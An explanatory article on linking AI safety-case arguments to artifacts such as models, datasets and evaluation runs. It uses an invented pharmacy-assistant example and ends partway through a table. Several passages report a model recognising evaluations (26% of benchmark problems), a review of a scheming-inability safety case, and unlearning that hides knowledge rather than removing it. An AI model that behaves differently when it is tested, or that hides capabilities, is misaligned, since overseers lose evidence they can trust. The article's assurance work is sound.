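# Trace links between safety arguments and AI system artifacts

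## What a safety argument contains and what a trace link records

A safety argument is a structured set of claims, based on evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Engineers usually call it a safety case, or an assurance case, which may also cover security and other properties. A trace link records a relation between one element of the argument and something the argument depends on, such as a requirement, a dataset, a model version or a test log. People record trace links so that when one of these things changes, they can find the parts of the argument to re-examine.

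According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and the automotive industry, healthcare and high-rise building safety have since followed. More recently, the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written them into their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues object that most of the AI work treats the argument as a justification for the single decision to deploy, whereas in the other industries it accompanies a system from early development to retirement. Keeping an argument true for years is hard without trace links, which are of little use if nobody opens the argument again after launch.

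AI systems also undergo more changes that can make a safety argument out of date. In aerospace or rail, once engineers have validated a system against fixed requirements, the argument stays largely the same until the next design change or certification. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that an AI system behaves differently under different prompts, and that its risks shift with further training, a new setting, or changes to its scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps). Many organisations also build on a model that another company maintains and may update without telling them.

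### The parts of the argument

In an invented example, a pharmacy chain puts an AI assistant on its website and wants to claim that the assistant names a dose at most once in every 1,000 questions customers ask about doses of prescription medicines. The model should decline to name a dose, but in a test it named one in answer to 2% of such questions. A filter then checks each answer before the customer sees it, and in a separate test the filter let through 5% of the answers that contained a dose. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

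The multiplication is an inference step, and the weakest part of the argument. It holds only if the filter misses 5% of the doses that *this model* wrongly outputs. If the odd phrasings that get a dose out of the model also get it past the filter, the true rate could be anything up to 2%, twenty times the limit. So the pharmacy needs a third claim beside the two test results, that the filter works as well on the doses this model wrongly outputs as it did in its own test. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) uses the software of a heating system as an illustration, and the argument for it has much the same shape. It has one claim for the control function, supported by simulation; one for the monitoring function, supported by testing; and one that the two are independent, supported by formal proof.

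An assumption and some context complete the pharmacy's argument. The argument assumes, without evidence, that customers write in English, the only language in the tests. The context, which readers need to understand the argument, specifies which medicines count as prescription medicines and that the claim concerns the public website rather than, say, a version for pharmacists. Each claim, inference step, assumption, statement of context or item of evidence is an *argument node*.

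Safety engineers commonly diagram these nodes in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) or Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) notation, which differ more in terminology than in content.

| Argument node | In the pharmacy's argument | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant names a dose in at most 1 in 1,000 dose questions | Goal | Claim |
| Inference step | Multiply the error rates of the two layers | Strategy | Argument |
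| Assumption | Customers write in English | Assumption | Claim without a justification |
| Context | The public website; the list of prescription medicines | Context | Explanatory material inside a claim |
| Evidence | The results of the model's test | Solution | Evidence |

GSN began at the University of York in the early 1990s. Its current definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). GSN also has a justification element, which explains why a claim or strategy is acceptable. Elements are joined by two kinds of arrow: "SupportedBy" runs from a claim to whatever supports it, and "InContextOf" runs to a context, assumption or justification. The arrows may never form a loop, so no claim can support itself, but several elements may point to the same one, so a single test result can support many claims.

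CAE comes from the firm Adelard, whose page *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* allows an author to leave out the argument element where the reasoning is simple or familiar to the intended readers. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains that in CAE, a claim asserted without justification becomes an assumption. Feakins and colleagues are stricter about leaving out the argument element. They criticise an AI safety template that puts evidence directly under a claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no reasoning in between. Including the argument is safer for tracing. If the pharmacy had left out its inference step, the diagram would have no node for the multiplication, and nowhere to record that it depends on the model and the filter together.

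### What a trace link records

Tracing comes from software engineering, where a link typically shows which piece of code implements which requirement. Orlena Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein wrote the classic statement of the problem in 1994, after a study with industry practitioners that *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017) describes as extensive. Gotel and Finkelstein found that the field lacked a common definition of requirements traceability, so they proposed "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement", forwards and backwards (quoted in *Advancing Trace Recovery Evaluation*, 2016). Following a requirement backwards leads to its origins, such as a regulation or a hazard someone wants to prevent, and following it forwards leads to the design, the code and the tests.

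An *artifact* is anything that people produce or use in building, testing or running a system and that they can store and name. In requirements work both ends of a link are artifacts. Guo, Steghöfer and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Processing for Requirements Traceability*, write the full set of links as a relation

$$R \subseteq S \times T$$

where *S* is a set of source artifacts, such as requirements, and *T* a set of target artifacts, such as code files. Out of all possible pairs of a source and a target, *R* contains the pairs that are in fact related. Safety arguments need a slightly wider version. With *N* for the argument nodes and *A* for the artifacts, the links form a set

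$$L \subseteq (N \times A) \cup (A \times A)$$

so that a trace link joins either a node to an artifact or one artifact to another. There is a trap here for anyone who borrows a requirements tool. *Enhancing Requirements Traceability Link Recovery* (2026) defines the target as the dependent end, since code depends on the requirement it implements. In a safety argument the node is the dependent end: the claim about the 2% depends on the test log, and the log would be the same if nobody had ever made the claim.

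Both notations already contain a simple trace link. A GSN solution is a reference to an item of evidence, and a CAE evidence node usually summarises a report and links to it. Other parts of an argument also depend on artifacts. For example, the pharmacy's context node depends on a list of medicines, and that list will change.

People follow trace links in two directions. A reviewer who wants to know what evidence supports the 2% figure follows them down from the claim. Under the claim is an evidence node, and a trace link connects that node to the log of one *evaluation run*, which is one execution of a test set against one exact configuration of the system. Further links connect the log to the test set, the model, the instructions the model received, and the *judge model*, a second AI model that graded the answers. These links lead to files that anyone with access can open.

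Suppose the pharmacy rewrites the model's instructions. Its staff start at the changed file and follow the trace links up to every evaluation run that used the old wording, then to the evidence nodes that cite those runs, and then along the argument's own SupportedBy arrows to the claims above. They reach the 2% claim and the claim that the filter does as well on this model's slips, because new instructions may lead to new kinds of slip. From there they reach the top claim. The links don't lead to the filter's 5% result, because the filter's own test did not involve the model, so the staff can leave that result alone.

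Engineers call this upward search, together with deciding what to revise or test again, *change impact analysis*. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that functional-safety standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 require it. Sahar Kokaly, who worked on car software at General Motors and contributed to the volume by Antoniol and colleagues, describes a partly automatic version that takes a model of the system, the safety argument, the links between the two and a description of the change, and returns the argument with the affected elements marked. Kokaly notes that the method cannot handle a change that adds something new to the system. For example, if the pharmacy gives its assistant a tool for looking up patient leaflets, which contain many doses, no link leads from the tool to any claim, so an upward search from it finds nothing.

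A trace link records that two things are related, but not whether the relation is good enough. The link from the 2% claim to its log could be accurate even if the test had only 50 questions and the model got one wrong. A model with a true error rate of 10% would do that well or better about one time in thirty, and at 10% the multiplication gives 5 in 1,000, five times the pharmacy's limit. SCSC states that writing an argument in GSN does not make it true, and *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) observes that GSN and similar notations leave it to the analyst to decide how far a piece of evidence reaches. A reviewer still has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient, though the links make that evidence easier to find.

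### The artifacts of an AI system

Research on tracing has mostly concerned ordinary software. Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 76 studies of how to recover missing links and found that nearly half dealt with the match between documentation and source code. An AI system has code and documentation too, but much of what determines its behaviour lies elsewhere. Its artifacts arise in roughly this order:

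1. Requirements set out what the system must and must not do, such as the pharmacy's limit on naming doses.
2. Raw data is the text, images or records that developers collect for training, and labelled data is material to which people or other models have attached the answers to learn from.
3. The training configuration fixes how training proceeds, including the starting model, the learning rate and the mix of data.
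4. Weights are the numbers that training produces, often billions of them, which determine how the model responds to an input.
5. The system prompt is the standing instruction that the model receives before a conversation begins, and tools are the programs it may call, such as a search of the pharmacy's stock.
6. Test sets are collections of inputs, usually with expected answers or rules for grading.
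7. Evaluation runs leave behind logs of what the system answered, which settings it ran with and how each answer scored.
8. Deployment settings govern the live system, from its output filters and usage limits to who may use it.

Even before anyone records a link, a safety argument can go wrong by not making clear which of these artifacts it covers. Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an outside team's review of that argument, found it unclear whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffolding, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. Adding a tool would require someone to check the claim again only under the wider reading.

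Developers already keep some of the records that tracing needs. *Provenance* is the record of which inputs and steps produced an artifact, and tools such as MLflow store settings and versions for this purpose, as *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) describes. Model cards, the short public descriptions that accompany many models, help less because, as *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes, they describe single artifacts without connecting them into a graph of dependencies. The paper also argues that the record should include decisions, such as the safety threshold that a candidate model had to meet before release, which are easy to forget because no training program outputs them. Even complete provenance does not link artifacts to the claims they support. It can show that a certain log came from a certain set of weights, but not that a claim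 about doses depends on that log.

Adding those missing links raises two questions. The first is what *granularity* they need, meaning how large the items they join should be, so that a change leads only to the argument nodes it affects. If the pharmacy links its top claim to "the assistant, release 3", every correction to the opening hours in the system prompt calls the whole argument into doubt. If it links single phrases to single sentences, someone has to maintain thousands of links. The second question is why links decay. *ReqToCode* (2026) points out that most tools keep links as notes separate from the work itself, so a developer can delete a function that implements a requirement without triggering a warning. When Antoniol and colleagues asked a workshop of traceability researchers how and when people update trace links, the answers included "rarely" and "when forced".

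## Where the links should end when the component is a trained model

Both questions rest on the assumption that a link has somewhere to end, as it does in ordinary software. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, engineers develop high-level software requirements from the system requirements. They then refine these into low-level requirements and a software architecture, which divides the program into components and defines how they connect. A programmer can write code from a low-level requirement without further information. The trace link at the bottom may be just a comment above a function, giving the requirement's number.

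Car makers work with a similar chain. As an indication of its size, the dataset in *Trust-Aware Multi-Agent Traceability* (2026) covers six vehicle subsystems, from emergency braking to infotainment, with 83 system requirements, 128 software requirements, 124 architectural components and 200 test specifications. The chain helps people find mistakes in both directions. A requirement with no code below it has probably been forgotten, and a function with no requirement above it may do something nobody wanted.

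### Why the chain stops at a neural network

Suppose a car must recognise obstacles in urban surroundings and uses a neural network to do so. Developers specify how such a model learns but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The code defines the network's layers, but the same code will recognise a pedestrian or miss one depending on the weights, and no single weight recognises pedestrians.

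Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, place the break one step higher, at the low-level requirement. Engineers use a network for a function like "recognise obstacles" because they cannot divide it into steps precise enough to program. In computer vision, decades of attempts to do so gave worse results. The difficulty therefore comes from the function itself, and better documentation of the network would not remove it.

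Aravantinos and Diehl then look for something that serves the same purpose as each missing artifact. A low-level requirement contains everything a programmer needs to write the code. For a neural network, a training framework such as PyTorch takes the programmer's place, so the equivalent of a low-level requirement is everything the framework needs to train the network.

| Ordinary software | Trained network |
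|---|---|
| High-level requirements | High-level requirements |
| Low-level requirements and software architecture | Training dataset, network architecture and learning configuration |
| Source code | Inference architecture and weights |
| High-level tests | Validation and test datasets |
| Low-level tests | No equivalent |

The learning configuration includes the learning rate, the random seeds, the software and hardware versions, and the loss function, which measures how wrong an answer is. Together with the data and the architecture, the configuration should uniquely determine the trained network. The inference architecture is the code that runs the finished network. It can differ from the training version because some operations, such as randomly switching off parts of the network, apply only during learning. Nobody can expect a network to pass all of the tests.

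Some of the new links are easy to make, such as the one from the weights to the version of the dataset they were trained on. Teams easily lose track of that version, but a fingerprint of the data can identify it. The link between a requirement and the training data is harder to make useful. If the car only has to work in cities, every image in the dataset shows a city, so every image gets the same link, which doesn't explain why any particular image was included.

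Aravantinos and Diehl therefore add a *domain coverage model* between the requirement and the images. It divides "urban" into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each image links to the part it shows, and each part links to the requirement. A part without images is a gap in the data, and an image that fits no part has no clear reason to be in the dataset. Writing the model also reveals disagreements, such as whether a stretch of motorway inside the city limits is urban. A part is probably too broad to justify any of its images if it has thousands of them, and too narrow to fill if it has hardly any. Aravantinos and Diehl give no numbers for these limits, and they let engineers revise the model after seeing the data, which is unusual for something that acts as a requirement.

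The SAFECOMP conference rejected the paper in 2019, and the paper includes the reviews. One reviewer raises a serious and valid objection, which is that the domain coverage model gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirement. A thousand images of roundabouts show only that the network had the chance to learn about roundabouts. The links are still useful for change impact analysis, because if the car maker expands to a city with trams, anyone can see that the domain coverage model has no part for trams.

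Even with a domain coverage model, engineers cannot explain the architecture and the learning configuration by pointing to requirements. They arrive at both by trial and error, and no requirement determines whether a network should have nineteen layers or twelve. Aravantinos and Diehl propose linking the decisions instead. Each version links to the previous version and its score on a single agreed metric, so a reviewer can check that every step was an improvement. The metric has to suit the function, which might mean accepting a car mistaken for a pedestrian but not a pedestrian mistaken for a car. If the team changes the metric halfway, it has to recheck the whole chain.

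A developer can cheat by delivering the last attempt as if it were the first. To prevent this, Aravantinos and Diehl consider making everyone start from a catalogue of simple approved networks and add one layer at a time, but some designs only show a benefit after several layers have been added. Suppliers may also object to sharing the history of their attempts, since it can reveal trade secrets. A rising score justifies choosing version 12 over version 11, but it doesn't show that version 12 is safe.

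The proposal covers only supervised learning, where each training example comes with the right answer, and it assumes a fixed dataset. Aravantinos and Diehl acknowledge that in autonomous driving the data usually keeps growing. They also leave open how to handle a network first trained on another task, because those early steps have no connection with the final requirement. Language models are trained this way, on a large amount of general text before anyone adapts them to a particular use.

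### A cage, an interpretable model or examples

Markus Borg, Cristofer Englund and Boris Durán had raised the same problem a year earlier in the volume by Antoniol and colleagues. They asked where the link from a requirement, such as stopping a car for crossing pedestrians, should end when it leads to a network. They named three possibilities for future work but did not test them: a safety cage around the network, a model of the network that humans can interpret, or the examples used to train and test it.

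A *safety cage* is a separate component that monitors the network and intervenes when it detects signs of a problem. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) gives an argument template for such a monitor, with separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour, and recovery actions for when a guard reacts. Engineers can often write a guard as ordinary code, so the usual chain of links down to low-level requirements works again. Retraining the network also leaves the guard's code unchanged.

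But a cage can only enforce what it can check. A few lines of code can stop a car from exceeding a speed limit, but a guard that notices a missed pedestrian has to recognise pedestrians itself, so it probably contains another network. The pharmacy's filter has the same problem if it is a trained classifier. The pharmacy's argument also needs the claim that the filter catches the wrong doses *this* model outputs, so an argument that uses a cage still depends on the model inside it. Bloomfield and colleagues likewise require a side claim to justify how the guards combine.

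An *interpretable model* would let the link continue into the network. Aravantinos and Diehl considered linking weights to the training data that influenced them most, but called it irrelevant in practice because nobody could interpret the role of a single neuron. That has changed for image models. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) collect the image patches that activate each neuron most strongly and feed them to CLIP, a model that places pictures and words in one mathematical space, with a picture of a dog near the word "dog". The average position of the patches (about 30 are enough) represents what the neuron responds to. A user can then type in a concept, find the nearest neurons, see how much they contributed to a decision and open the training images that activate them most strongly.

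Dreyer and colleagues apply this to a melanoma classifier, comparing the concepts it encodes with the ABCDE rule that doctors use to judge moles. For example, a neuron that responded to a ruler beside the mole would match nothing in the rule. So a claim that the classifier relies on medically valid features could link to particular neurons, and from those neurons to images.

Most language model researchers had given up on interpreting individual neurons because a single one often responds to unrelated things. They trained additional models, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts, but a link into an autoencoder ends in an approximation of the network. Several groups returned to the neurons themselves in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that neurons describe the computation as sparsely as autoencoders do. *Neural Networks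 Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) argues that most neurons are understandable, and reports an image model in which 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. Its companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), presents neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely.

For somebody maintaining links to neurons, the number of neurons a link must cover matters more than their share of the model's neurons. In one language model, Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons they tested for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty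 times as many per token as the smallest.

Facts are also usually spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, but that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong. They also found a neuron in a Llama model that adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. An automated description of when that neuron activates does not mention "John" at all, so a trace link that relied on the description would mislead a reviewer about the neuron, even if it identified the correct one.

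Interpretability already helps check claims that a model has lost some dangerous knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of models before and after "unlearning" and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A test log alone could show the same low score in either case. Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in earlier training, so some links might survive an update, but they are unlikely to survive a switch to a newly trained model.

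Another approach is to build networks that are easier to read from the start. Barez and colleagues describe a method that forces most weights to zero during training, leaving small circuits for particular tasks. But the method needs much more computing power, and the circuits are hard to keep readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far below the size of today's leading language models.

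Since 2017, the interpretable model has become a realistic end point for links from claims about *how* a model reaches its answers. A claim about how often the model fails should also link to other evidence, because a description of a neuron doesn't include an error rate.

*Training and test examples* are the easiest end point to use, since developers already store them. Test examples are stronger evidence than training examples because they show what the network did. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) generates test examples from written requirements with an "if" part, which describes a situation, and a "shall" part, which limits what the network may do in it. For example, if another vehicle is no more than 10 metres ahead in the same lane, the network shall not accelerate the car. The method labels training images with the terms used in the requirement, fine-tunes an image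 generator on the images that satisfy the "if" part, and uses it to produce new ones. The "shall" part becomes the pass condition, which in this example is an acceleration of zero or less. Every test therefore traces to a requirement. Across 23 requirements and four datasets, the method produced tests that revealed faults.

The example is based on a Virginia law against following too closely, but Mozumder and colleagues deliberately made the requirement weaker than the law. A car that accelerates while following too closely breaks the law, but one that only fails to brake passes the test and may also break the law. The generator is another artifact to link. Before fine-tuning, its images showed cars driving the wrong way, and the camera's viewpoint shifted from image to image.

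### The chain in AMLAS

Links to examples are much stronger when something connects the examples to the original hazard. The University of York's method for this is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the method using a network that detects stop signs. AMLAS gives every artifact a letter and puts the same letter on the nodes of its GSN argument patterns, so the method provides the trace links from nodes to artifacts.

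| Step | Artifact and its letter | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| System safety requirement | System safety requirements (A) | The vehicle obeys all traffic signs |
| Requirement on the component | Safety requirements allocated to the ML component (E) | It detects a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres |
| ML safety requirement | ML safety requirements (H) | Mean average precision is at least 0.90, across the listed ranges of weather, light and damage |
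| Data requirement | Data requirements (L) | All signs occur on UK roads; every viable combination of conditions has samples |
| Dataset | Development data (N), internal test data (O), verification data (P) | Images from Germany, without the signs that the UK does not use, plus synthetic heavy rain |
| Model | ML model (V), with its development log (U) | A YOLO object detector that starts from the weights of an autonomous truck's network |
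| Verification result | ML verification results (Z) | The level of fog at which the detector stops meeting its requirement |
| Deployment | Deployment assumptions log (DD), integration test results (HH) | The verification tests, run again on the vehicle's own hardware |

The data requirements serve as a domain coverage model, and such a model grows quickly. The example lists six conditions: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. With three or four levels each, they give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, including any impossible ones.

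The chain works well for tracing the effects of changes. If the car maker replaces the camera, staff start from the requirement that the images represent what the vehicle's camera sees, then follow the links to the datasets, the verification results, and the claims that rest on them. Tracing the deployment step also reveals an easily missed change. The vehicle's hardware may need a compressed version of the network with less precise weights, so the weights in the car are no longer the ones that passed verification.

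The weakest link runs from the component's requirements to the ML safety requirement. Mean average precision combines missed signs, false detections and location errors into one number, so a score of 0.90 does not by itself mean that the detector finds signs in 95% of frames. AMLAS therefore has a separate claim, supported by validation results, that the ML requirements are a valid development of the component's requirements. Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise metrics as an open question, and say that AMLAS is mainly for conventional networks, such as image classifiers, rather than large language models.

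### General-purpose language models

Nobody at the company that trained the pharmacy's model wrote a requirement about doses of prescription medicines. A general-purpose language model has no separate requirement for each thing it can do, so there is nothing to derive data requirements from. If the pharmacy uses the model over the internet, it cannot inspect the training data or the weights. Its links have to end in artifacts that it controls or can observe.

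The system prompt is not a substitute for a low-level requirement, because it only records an instruction. It may contain the sentence "Do not name doses", which matches the pharmacy's requirement almost word for word, but the model still named a dose in answer to 2% of the questions. A link to the prompt is necessary because a change to that sentence can change the result, but only the evaluation run shows how the model responded to the instruction.

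Evaluation runs have limits too. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes layered safeguards for generative AI, acknowledges three in its own tests: asking each question only once misses the variation between answers, behaviour can drift afterwards, and zero observed failures do not show that the chance of failure is negligible. If a model answers 375 independent questions without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 0.8% at the usual 95% confidence level, eight times the pharmacy's limit of 1 in 1,000. To support that limit directly, the pharmacy would need about 3,000 questions and no failures. Missing grades shrink the sample further. In *SAGE*, only 449 of 1,588 attempts to obtain a grade from a judge model succeeded, so a link should lead to a log of how many answers received a grade.

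A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, an account of research by Anthropic, describes a method that translates a model's internal activations into English. The translations showed signs that the model took its task for an evaluation on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. An argument that relies on evaluation runs therefore also needs to claim that behaviour in the test carries over to real use, and that claim needs its own links, for example to logs from the live system.

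Safeguards outside the model, such as filters and monitoring, are the language-model version of the safety cage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the evidence that OpenAI's framework suggests for their robustness: attacks by automated tools and experts, the number of successful jailbreaks found in past deployments, and results from public bounties and benchmarks. All of these are good end points once they exist, but a link to a test that someone might run later does not yet support the safety argument. The assessment gives the framework only 25% for proof that its measures suffice, because the framework does not explicitly commit to these tests and leaves the judgement to an internal group when the time comes.

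Deployment limits restrict who can use a system and for what, and they can keep it offline altogether. *SAGE*, for example, would keep a model offline if it falls below the threshold or lacks working monitoring and a way to roll back. Such a limit can support a safety argument only if the argument is linked to the release decision. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found no clear link for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model card cites the safety argument, but the reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it in the deployment decision or meant it as research.

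The greatest loss is precision in tracing what a change affects. In AMLAS, links lead from a new camera to one data requirement and then to whatever depends on it. When a provider updates a language model, the pharmacy learns at best that the weights are different, and it has to repeat every evaluation run that used the old ones. Missing links also no longer help people find unwanted functions. In ordinary software, a function without a requirement is a warning sign, but most of what a language model can do has no requirement behind it, so people have to search for unwanted behaviour with open-ended tests.

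Coverage is easier to recover. The pharmacy cannot apply a domain coverage model to the training data, but it can apply one to its test set, with parts for types of medicine, question phrasing and language. The part for languages other than English would be empty, which would reveal the pharmacy's untested assumption.

Lee and colleagues divide claims about AI systems into assertion-based, constraint-based and capability-based claims. Asking more narrowly what a claim is about helps in choosing where its link should end.

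| Type of claim | Suitable end point | What the link leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code enforces a fixed limit | Low-level requirement, code and tests of the safeguard | Whether the limit prevents the harm |
| The training data covers the conditions of use | Domain coverage model or data requirements, and the datasets | Whether the network learned from the data |
| A network performs a defined task well enough | Verification results, with the verification data and the ML safety requirement | Whether the metric reflects safety |
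| A design choice improved the network | The earlier version and both scores on the agreed metric | Whether the improved version is safe |
| A model relies on valid features | Neurons or circuits in one exact set of weights, with the images or texts that activate them | How often the model fails |
| A language model rarely does something harmful | Evaluation runs of the whole configuration, including the system prompt | Rare failures, and behaviour outside tests |
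| A model lacks a dangerous capability | Evaluation runs by testers who try hard to bring it out, with a comparison of neurons where the weights are available | Methods the testers did not try |
| Harm stays limited even if the model fails | Tests of filters and monitoring, deployment settings and the release decision | Failures that get past the model and the safeguards together |

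## Identifying models, datasets and evaluation runs so that a link points to one thing

Once the pharmacy decides to link its 2% claim to an evaluation run, someone has to record which run it was and which model, instructions and test questions it used. If they record a name that can later refer to something else, the link will still open but may lead to the wrong thing.

### Re-pointable names and fixed identifiers

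A *re-pointable name* leads to whatever its owner currently attaches to it. Examples include folder paths, product names, labels such as "latest", and branches in Git, a version control system. A *fixed identifier* always refers to the same content. A Git commit ID is fixed because Git computes it from the files and their history.

The spelling of a model name doesn't show whether it is a fixed version or an alias. Anthropic states that `claude-sonnet-4-6` refers to one fixed snapshot and that any update gets a new ID, but `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. Google Cloud's table of automatically updated aliases maps `gemini-2.0-flash` to `gemini-2.0-flash-001`, but maps `gemini-2.5-pro` to itself. Anyone who finds `gemini-2.5-pro` in an old test report therefore cannot tell whether it refers to the alias or the version.

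Google replaces the model behind a "latest" alias at every release, with two weeks' notice by email, and says only that its stable models "usually don't change". Anthropic's *Models overview* recommends specific versions over aliases for production. If a test has to use an Anthropic alias, staff can look up the model ID it currently points to through Anthropic's API, as *Ottieni un modello* ("Get a model") describes. They need to do this during the run, because the alias may point to a different model a week later.

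Datasets have the same problem. Inspect, an open-source model evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can load a test set from the sharing site Hugging Face at a chosen "revision". The revision can be a branch or a commit (according to the changelog that Safety CLI reproduces), but only a commit is fixed.

### How a hash and a tree of hashes work

A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short string, its *fingerprint*. The widely used SHA-256 produces 64 characters, however large the file is. Changing a single letter gives an unrelated fingerprint. For example, the fingerprint of the text "hello" begins with `2cf24dba`, and that of "Hello" with `185f8db3`. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, so two people who compute the same one can safely assume they have the same file.

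A tree of hashes, or *Merkle tree*, shows which part of a dataset changed, whereas a single fingerprint for the whole dataset shows only that something changed. For example, a test set might have four questions, with the made-up fingerprints 12, 47, 83 and 31. We join two fingerprints by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results and keeping the last two digits. (A real tree would use SHA-256 for this step too.) Then somebody corrects a typo in question 3.

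| Item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Question 2 | 47 | 47 |
| Question 3 | 83 | 20 |
| Question 4 | 31 | 31 |
| Questions 1 and 2 together | 65 | 65 |
| Questions 3 and 4 together | 66 | 77 |
| The whole test set | 57 | 34 |

The bottom line differs, so the test set has changed. The first pair still gives 65, so the change must be in the second pair, and one more comparison shows that it is in question 3. The search would take ten steps in a test set of 1,024 questions.

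The pharmacy can also use the tree to prove, without showing the other questions, that question 3 was in its original test set. It gives an auditor the question and the numbers 31 and 65. The auditor computes 83 from the question, then 66, then 57, and compares 57 with the number the pharmacy published at the time of the test.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses SHA-256 trees in a similar way and states that the fingerprints reveal nothing about private content. That is true only if the content is hard to guess. If a secret answer is either "yes" or "no", anyone can compute the fingerprints of both and see which one matches. Adding a random secret value to each item before hashing prevents this. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving which model produced an answer, adds such a value to every item in the tree.

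### What to fix for each artifact

A fingerprint of a model's weights should cover every file that affects the result. Many teams adapt a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the original file unchanged. A link to the original file alone would still appear valid after somebody replaced the adapter, so *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* computes one fingerprint over both.

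Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory but also changes the model's behaviour somewhat. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Llama 3.1 with 4-bit weights, which got 51.4% of the questions right on a multiple-choice knowledge test. The 16-bit version got 58.9%, though it also ran with a different context size. On toxic answers the two were close, at 2.4% and 2.6%. Schnabl and colleagues do the conversion inside secure hardware, which signs a statement connecting the original model's fingerprint to the smaller model's. They say this can convince others that testing the smaller model is a valid approximation of testing the original, which seems generous given the 7.5-point gap on the knowledge test. The signed statement shows where the smaller model came from, but a safety argument also needs a separate claim that the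 two behave alike.

A *dataset* can change in four ways while its name stays the same: someone adds raw material, changes the filters, splits it differently into training and test data, or revises the labels. The simplest protection is to fingerprint the final files, which identifies the data, and to keep the scripts, their commits and the random seed, which show how the data was produced. Some tools, such as FG-Trac, log every sample separately. Labels are worth fingerprinting separately because people often revise them without changing the questions. If the pharmacy decides that "half a tablet" counts as a dose, the 2% figure may change even though the questions are the same.

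The *deployed system* has the longest list of identifying details. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a method for checking hosted models, treats the thing under test as a served model rather than a set of weights. Its identity includes the model family, version, numerical precision, text-generation settings, and interface behaviour, such as the format of tool calls. The pharmacy adds the system prompt, each tool's code, the tool description that the model reads, the sources it searches, and the output filter with its threshold.

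A fingerprint is of little use for a source that changes by the hour, such as the pharmacy's stock, so it is better to log exactly what each search returned. The fingerprints of all the other parts can be listed in one file, a *manifest*, whose own fingerprint then identifies the whole release. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) has a public agency sign and publish such a manifest when it adopts its policy, with fingerprints of the model, the software that runs it, the grading rubric and the prompt template. The agency then cannot later change which configuration counts as the correct one.

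For an *evaluation run*, people often forget to identify the harness, the program that sends the questions and grades the answers. One update to the Inspect harness changed how its scorers handle numbers written with exponents, so the same answer could get a different grade before and after it. In autumn 2026 UK AISI fixed an error that could give the step approving tool calls different arguments from those the tool received, and another that made some incomplete logs look empty. A score is hard to compare with other scores without the harness version. The judge model needs to be identified as precisely as the tested model, including the exact wording of its grading prompt.

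### A record of one evaluation run

This invented record covers the test behind the pharmacy's 2% claim. It shortens the fingerprints, which a real record would give in full.

| Item | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Run | `dose-2026-10-26-a`, 26 October 2026, 09:14 to 10:02 UTC, completed without errors |
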